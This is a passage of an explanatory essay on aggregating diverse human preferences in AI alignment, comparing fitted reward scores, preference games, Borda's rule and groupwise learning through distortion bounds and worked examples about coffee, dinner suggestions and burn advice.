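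One inequality is enough to compare the two methods when the game picks a single response. Let o be the response with the lowest average cost, w the response that the rule chooses, and D the distance between them. Suppose a share q of users prefers w to o. Each of these users must be at least D/2 from o, or they would be closer to o than to w, so o's average cost is at least qD/2. For everyone else, w costs at most D more than o. The average cost of w is therefore at most

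1 + (1 − q)D/(qD/2) = 2/q − 1

times that of o.

A Condorcet winner has q above one half, so its distortion is below 3. It can come close to 3, for example when the tea drinkers are at tea and the 51% who prefer coffee are almost halfway between the two drinks, very slightly nearer coffee. If the drinks are one unit apart, coffee's average distance from users is about 0.745 and tea's is about 0.255, a ratio of 2.92. The game still picks coffee because the win rate doesn't measure how slight the majority's preference is.

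Moses Charikar and colleagues proved in 2024 that the distortion is at most 3 for every maximal lottery, including those that mix responses. According to Cai and colleagues, no rule that uses only pairwise totals can guarantee less than 3. So in this model too, the game gives the best guarantee a developer can get from win rates alone.

Borda's rule does much worse here. With m responses, each user who prefers o to w adds at least one point to o's Borda lead over w, and each user who prefers w reduces that lead by at most m − 1 points. The rule can therefore choose w only if q is at least 1/m, which gives a distortion of at most 2m − 1.

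The rule can come arbitrarily close to this limit. Suppose there are ten replies and 88% of users are at the first one. The other nine replies are versions of one other answer, all at distance 1 from the first, and the remaining 12% of users are halfway between the two answers and lean towards the nine. All users rank the nine versions in the same order. The top version wins 12% of its comparisons with the first reply and all of its comparisons with the other eight versions, for a Borda score of 0.90, while the first reply scores 0.88. Borda's rule therefore picks the top version, whose average distance from users is 0.94, over the first reply, whose average distance is 0.06.

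The example assumes that everyone reliably chooses the same version among nine that are equally far away. Real users would probably split about evenly between near-identical replies, so the first reply would win easily. This is why the bound Gölz and colleagues prove for the score under separate draws doesn't grow with the number of responses. The distance model therefore probably overstates Borda's disadvantage. Near-copies can still change a fitted score when users make mistakes, though, as the second copy of the curt burn reply did.

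Rules that use more than win rates can improve on the maximal lottery. Charikar and colleagues mixed it with a second rule and reduced the distortion to 2.753. *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (Ye, August 2026) reduced it to 2.5 by tossing a coin to choose between a maximal lottery and a *veto lottery*. Fabian Frank independently found the same rule. In the veto lottery, each candidate starts with a score equal to its share of first choices. Each voter then steadily lowers the score of their least favourite remaining candidate, and the lottery draws a candidate in proportion to its average score over the process. The mixture helps because the two lotteries fail in different situations. In the coffee and tea example, the veto lottery would often pick tea.

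Cai and colleagues have since achieved lower distortion without mixing rules. They look for a policy such that, if two of its replies compete with any other reply, that other reply is a random user's favourite of the three at most one time in three. Cai and Zheng's method for offering several replies relies on the same condition, but here the user sees only one. This policy lowers the distortion from 3 to 7/3. A more elaborate version of the game reaches 2.1248, and no randomised rule can go below 2.1126.

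To find the simpler of these policies, a developer must know how often each reply is the favourite among three, which can't be worked out from pairwise win rates. Full rankings like those from InstructGPT's contractors contain this information, but splitting them into pairs discards it.

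## What changes when raters can be told apart?

The fitted score and the preference game both work from pooled win rates, which leave out who gave each answer. Both also train a policy that treats all users alike. Suppose half of users value coffee at 1 and tea at 0, and the other half value tea at 1 and coffee at 0. A policy that suggests coffee with probability p gives the coffee drinkers an average utility of p and the tea drinkers 1 − p, so the overall average is ½ whatever p is. No method of training such a policy can do better, even with perfect knowledge of everyone's utilities. But Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that a policy that takes the user's group as an input can suggest each group's preferred drink, for an average utility of 1.

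The same information resolves some of the earlier examples. If the college assistant has each student's family income, it can mention the Pell Grant only to the poorer students. Average utility is then 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 1.2 for always mentioning the grant and 0 for never mentioning it. The majority cycle among the burn replies also disappears within each group, because everyone in a group ranks the replies the same way.

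In both cases the fitted score does as well as the game, provided the developer fits it to each group separately. The two methods give different results again when the groups don't predict raters' preferences well. If a developer sorts the burn raters by age, and one age group turns out to be 51% accuracy raters and 49% brevity raters, the game gives that group reply A, the narrow majority's favourite, and the score gives it reply B, as with the dinner suggestions.

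New evidence also suggests that the choice of objective matters less than the worst cases implied. Gölz and colleagues left open how much average utility the fitted score can lose when the compared responses come from the reference policy. According to Brodkey and colleagues, Oko and colleagues (2026) have since studied this case for a version of the method that caps the fitted scores before training the policy. The distortion of this version grows at most in proportion to β, as the game's does, though its constant may be larger.

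### One policy for overlapping groups

User groups overlap, so a developer can't just solve a separate preference game for each one. A woman over 45 who works from home belongs to at least three groups but can receive only one policy. Treating every combination of memberships as its own group doesn't scale, because 20 attributes give over a million combinations and most would have almost no data.

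Brodkey and colleagues' method, *groupwise learning from human feedback*, trains one policy whose output depends on which groups the user belongs to. The developer names the groups in advance and identifies a user's groups from information such as account settings, custom instructions or saved memory. Each training user makes one comparison.

1. Each group has a policy of its own, which starts at the reference policy, and a weight.
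2. When a user arrives, the algorithm uses the weights to blend the policies of all the groups that the user belongs to.
3. The user compares two responses. One comes from the blend, and the algorithm picks the other at random from the remaining responses.
4. If the blend gave the winner probability w and the loser probability l, the winner scores l/(w + l) and the loser scores −w/(w + l). Other responses score zero.
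5. Each of the user's groups shifts its policy towards the winner and away from the loser, within a fixed KL limit. A group's weight rises if its policy had a positive average score, and falls if the average was negative.
6. After the last comparison, the final policy for any user is the average of the blends for that user's memberships over all rounds.

If the blend gives the winner 30% and the loser 10%, the winner scores 0.25 and the loser −0.75. The blend's average score is always zero, in this case 0.3 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.75 = 0. A group's weight therefore rises when its policy looks better than the blend its members get, which pulls the blend towards that policy.

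The trained policy approximately satisfies the equilibrium property for every named group at once. Averaged over a group's members, no fixed policy within the KL limit beats it by more than a small margin. The distortion proof from the preference game then applies inside each group. With enough data and β = 5, each group gets at least 39% of the average utility of its own best fixed policy.

That factor can't be improved if memberships reveal nothing about taste. When they do, the guarantee gets much better. It depends on how much more utility a group's members would average if each received their personal favourite than they would under the group's best single policy. At β = 5, apart from sampling error, the trained policy falls short of that best policy by at most 1.53 times this difference. For example, if favourites would average 0.80 and the best single policy averages 0.78, the trained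 policy gets at least 0.749, or 96% of the best.

Sampling error is the weak point. With m possible responses, T comparisons and a group that makes up a share p of users, the margin in the guarantee is

8√x + 8x, where x = (m − 1)H/(Tp).

H is the KL limit plus terms that grow with the logarithm of the number of groups. Suppose there are four responses, six groups and a KL limit of 0.5, and a developer wants 95% confidence that no fixed policy wins more than 55% of comparisons within a group that makes up 14% of users. The developer would need about 1.35 million comparisons.

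The algorithm also saves its state at every round. That is easy for a short list of responses, but for a language model it could mean storing very many copies of the network.

### Coffee, and why the sky is blue

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They set aside 375 of the 3,744 people who had rated all four, and used this sample to help choose groups. The remaining 3,369 people formed one group. The other five groups were the 483 of them aged 45 or over, the 759 women, the 815 who rated their own coffee expertise at 4 or below, the 767 with children and the 1,424 who worked from home.

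The researchers rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1 and treated them as utilities. Each person in the training data supplied one simulated comparison, in which the coffee with the higher rating won and a coin toss settled ties. All the policies had to stay within a KL divergence of 0.5 from an even mix of the four coffees. The researchers measured each group's distortion relative to that group's best fixed policy, using the ratings of people outside the training data. They repeated this over 100 splits of the data, recording the distortion of the worst-served group each time.

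In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, rated four correct and two wrong answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" It did so while playing sixteen personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred style. The table gives the average distortion of the worst-served group in each study.

| Policy | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
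| Ordinary preference game | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Groupwise algorithm with only the group of everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Even mix, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, a distortion of 1.28 means the worst-served group got about 78% of the utility its own best policy would have given it, and 1.08 means about 93%. The difference in distortion between groupwise learning and the ordinary game has a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.25. The game had worse distortion than no training. It moved everybody towards the coffees most people liked, which raised average utility but lowered it for several of the smaller groups. Loosening the KL limit increased distortion for the game and slightly reduced it for groupwise learning.

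For the whole population, distortion was nearly the same for groupwise learning (0.992) and the game (1.005). (Distortion can be below 1 because the benchmark is a single fixed policy.) So knowing the groups changed how utility was distributed much more than it changed the total.

The choice of comparisons explains little of the gain. When groupwise learning used the same randomly chosen pairs as the game, its worst-group distortion for coffee was still only 1.09. Groupwise learning also still did better when raters were inconsistent, with a distortion of 1.09 at β = 4, compared with 1.27 for the game.

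The experiment doesn't show that a game is the best way to use group information, because the researchers didn't compare it with fitting a separate score to each group. They also explored the coffee data before choosing the groups, and they picked several whose tastes ran against the population's, where sorting can help most. The theory doesn't explain the result either. With about 3,000 comparisons, the formula above allows a margin of up to 2.5 for people aged 45 or over, but no margin can exceed 1 anyway.

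The sky study is weaker evidence about people. The personas' traits defined the groups, so the groups were bound to predict the ratings to the extent that the model followed its instructions. The study also built each simulated respondent by randomly combining ratings that the model had generated separately under the same persona.

### Two answers from the same rater

A developer who knows nothing else about the raters can still learn from knowing which answers came from the same person. Asking each rater twice can distinguish two populations that have the same win rate. Raters pick y both times in a quarter of cases if everyone is indifferent between y and y', but in half of cases if the population is evenly divided between firm opposing views.

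In general, if rater i picks y with probability pᵢ, the share of raters who pick it twice is the average of pᵢ². Subtracting the square of the win rate leaves the variance of pᵢ between raters, which is 0 for the indifferent population and 0.25 for the divided one. For the two sore-knee populations it is 0 and 0.16. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the related point that standard estimators can't recover the variance between users from anonymous data, but can recover it from pairs of choices by the same person.

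The second question can differ from the first. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that each response has numerical features and that a rater's utility is a weighted sum of them. They also assume that the developer can ask about any combination of features, and that every rater's weights have the same overall size, so no rater cares more overall than another.

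Under these assumptions, even one comparison per rater is enough to identify the response with the highest average utility, because the trade-offs raters accept show how strong their preferences are. For example, a richer student who barely minds reading about the grant will accept a reply that mentions it if that reply is slightly clearer, while a poorer student won't give up the information about the grant for a slightly clearer reply.

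One comparison per rater still doesn't show how widely utilities vary. Suppose half of raters want warmer replies, half want cooler ones, and nobody cares about length. In a second population, tastes for warmth and brevity point in every direction equally often. Each taste in either population has an equally common opposite, so every question splits the raters evenly. Suppose we ask each rater whether they'd like a reply to be warmer, and also whether they'd like it to be warmer and shorter by equal amounts. The two answers always agree in the first population but agree 75% of the time in the second, because the directions they ask about are 45 degrees apart out of a possible 180.

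Ge and colleagues prove that a developer can identify the whole distribution of tastes from two comparisons per rater, or from one graded comparison per rater that also records whether the preference is strong. The developer can then choose an objective that accounts for inequality, such as average utility minus a multiple of its standard deviation.

Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram and colleagues also found one comparison per rater insufficient for such objectives, in a model where raters choose by the logistic rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites the same work as a reason to collect ternary or other richer feedback. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* compares another option, letting raters abstain, with forced choices and repeated questions.

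Two answers are not enough once utilities can vary without restriction. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how often to put the same pair to the same user on the same task. If a user picks y in W out of d repeats, one of their methods estimates the gap between that user's utilities as

(H_W − H_(d−W))/β, where H_n = 1 + ½ + … + 1/n and H₀ = 0,

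and averages the estimates over users.

Suppose β = 5, 22% of users prefer y by 0.4, and 78% prefer y' by 0.1. Response y is better by 0.01 on average but wins only 48.8% of comparisons. If each user compares the pair twice, the estimate for that user is 1.5/β when y wins both, −1.5/β when it loses both, and zero otherwise. The average of these estimates always has the same sign as y's win rate minus one half, so the second answer shows how much users disagree but doesn't correct the ranking. In this example, the method needs seven comparisons per user before it ranks y first.

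The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of one over the gap in average utility, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better in the worst case. Another of their methods varies the number of repeats at random and needs only a constant number on average.

But the analysis treats repeated answers as independent, which they aren't if people answer from memory. Platforms may also lack repeated answers from the same person. Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user across all questions.

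### Separate groups, one policy

Sometimes a developer can tell raters apart during training but must still give everyone the same policy. One option is to fit a reward to each group and train the policy to maximize the lowest average reward among the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed this in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), arguing that ordinary RLHF can follow a majority and ignore a minority.

For the dinner suggestions, suppose the meat eaters value steak at 1, risotto at 0.6 and soup at 0, while the vegetarians value risotto at 1, soup at 0.5 and steak at 0.

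| Policy | Meat eaters (51%) | Vegetarians (49%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always steak | 1 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Always risotto | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Highest minimum: steak 29%, risotto 71% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Raising the minimum from 0.6 to 0.71 lowers the average from 0.80 to 0.71. The objective also doesn't depend on group size, so the optimal policy would be the same if the meat eaters were 1% of users.

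Comparisons also don't fix the zero point of a fitted score. Adding 0.5 to all the vegetarians' scores leaves every prediction about them unchanged, but the policy that maximizes the worst-off group's score then suggests steak 64% of the time instead of 29%. The developer has to decide how to line up the groups' scales, and that decision largely determines which group counts as worst off.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization* (Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) avoids comparing rewards by minimising the largest training loss of any group. Brodkey and colleagues object that a group below the maximum can still be far from its own best result. Suppose one group is evenly split on every comparison. Its logistic loss can't go below ln 2, or 0.69, which is the loss of a policy that has learned nothing. A second group that agrees 80% of the time could reach 0.50, but reducing its loss doesn't lower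 the maximum, so the objective doesn't reward learning that group's preferences.

One compromise, which Latham and Moharrami studied in 2026, is to maximise the population's average subject to a minimum for each protected group. With a minimum of 0.6 for both groups, the dinner policy would always suggest risotto. Setting these minimums still requires a common scale.

Another approach keeps differing preferences separate without any information about who the raters are. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) fits a small set of reward functions. For each pair of responses, the share of functions that favour one should match the share of raters who do. Each function has its own consistent ranking, unlike distributional scores, which give each response a range of values. The set as a whole can reproduce a majority cycle.

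For the burn replies, the set would need weights of 40%, 35% and 25% on the three groups' actual rankings. The win rates of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.60 add up to 2, so raters agree with two of the three majorities on average. No single ranking can agree with more than two, so every rater must agree with exactly two, and only the three groups' rankings do that.

Usually the win rates allow a wider range of weightings. In the earlier example, where one rater ranked three responses E, D, F and the other ranked them F, D, E, half of the weight could go to a function that puts D first, although neither rater does. The set also treats raters' mistakes as real preferences, as the proportional policy does.

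Halpern and colleagues list several ways a developer can use such a set, including showing several replies, drafting a consensus statement, drawing a function at random, or picking the function that best matches a user's stated preference. The last option again depends on information about the user.

The preference game can also keep criteria separate. In 2020, Bhatia and colleagues proposed a game with one payoff per criterion. In the burn example, raters would say which reply is more accurate, which is shorter and which is warmer, and the policy would have three win rates against any opponent.

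With a single payoff, some policy always guarantees a win rate of one half. With three, no policy can guarantee this on every criterion. If the opponent always gives A, the most accurate reply, a policy's win rate on accuracy is half the probability that the policy gives A. The same holds for B on brevity and C on warmth. The best win rate a policy can guarantee on all three criteria is therefore one sixth, which it achieves by giving each reply a third of the time.

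That policy recommends butter even more often than the ordinary equilibrium does, so treating the criteria equally is a poor aim for this prompt. With separate payoffs, a developer can set a different aim, such as requiring the policy to win at least 45% of comparisons on accuracy against any opponent. The policy then has to give A at least 90% of the time. This approach requires three judgements per pair instead of one, and the developer must decide explicitly how much each criterion matters. In a pooled win rate, the criteria that raters happened to use determine those weights implicitly.

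### Objections to sorting users

Groupwise learning protects only the groups that a developer names. If the developer doesn't list students from poorer families, the college assistant can meet its guarantee for every listed group and still leave out the grant. With Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm, going from 6 groups to 600 only about doubles the number of comparisons needed for the same accuracy. Discovering groups from the answers is harder. Gölz and colleagues point out that a developer can't cluster unlabelled users who each made a single comparison.

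Identifying a small group doesn't provide the data needed to serve it. In the earlier calculation, reducing a group from 14% of users to 1% raises the number of comparisons needed from 1.35 million to about 20 million. Personalisation methods need less data because they assume that people's tastes vary along a few shared dimensions. This lets them estimate a new user's tastes from a handful of answers, as Halpern and colleagues describe. They probably work worst for people with unusual tastes that few others share, who are often the minority the developer was worried about.

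The groupwise policy also raises a privacy problem, because it needs a user's group memberships in training and again whenever the person asks something. For the college assistant, that means family income. Students could choose whether to disclose it. In the coffee study, people who didn't report an attribute were left out of the groups it defined but still counted in the group of everyone. But a student who doesn't disclose income then gets a policy shaped mostly by richer students. The assistant could avoid this by asking every student whether they want information about financial aid. Repeated comparisons are less intrusive, because a random label can link two answers without identifying who gave them.

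Sorting can also reinforce people's existing beliefs. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may narrow the information people see, and they cite calls to limit it. In the burn question, for example, giving the warmth raters their favourite answer means telling all of them to use butter. This counts as a success under the guarantee because utility is measured by what people choose.

A developer can personalise the manner of a reply while keeping the facts fixed. For the burn question, this means removing C from the options and writing a reply that is both kind and correct. Someone must then decide what counts as fact and what counts as taste, which is easy for butter but harder for a contested political question.

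Some questions need a single answer for everyone, such as how to word a notice that a whole town will read, or when an assistant should help with dangerous chemistry. A group that wants fewer safeguards shouldn't get its own rule if other people bear the risk. Knowing who the raters are still helps, because it shows which groups lose under each option and allows floors or other protections. But if half the town wants one wording and half wants the other, this is the same as the coffee and tea example with one policy for everybody, and more information about the raters can't raise the average above ½.
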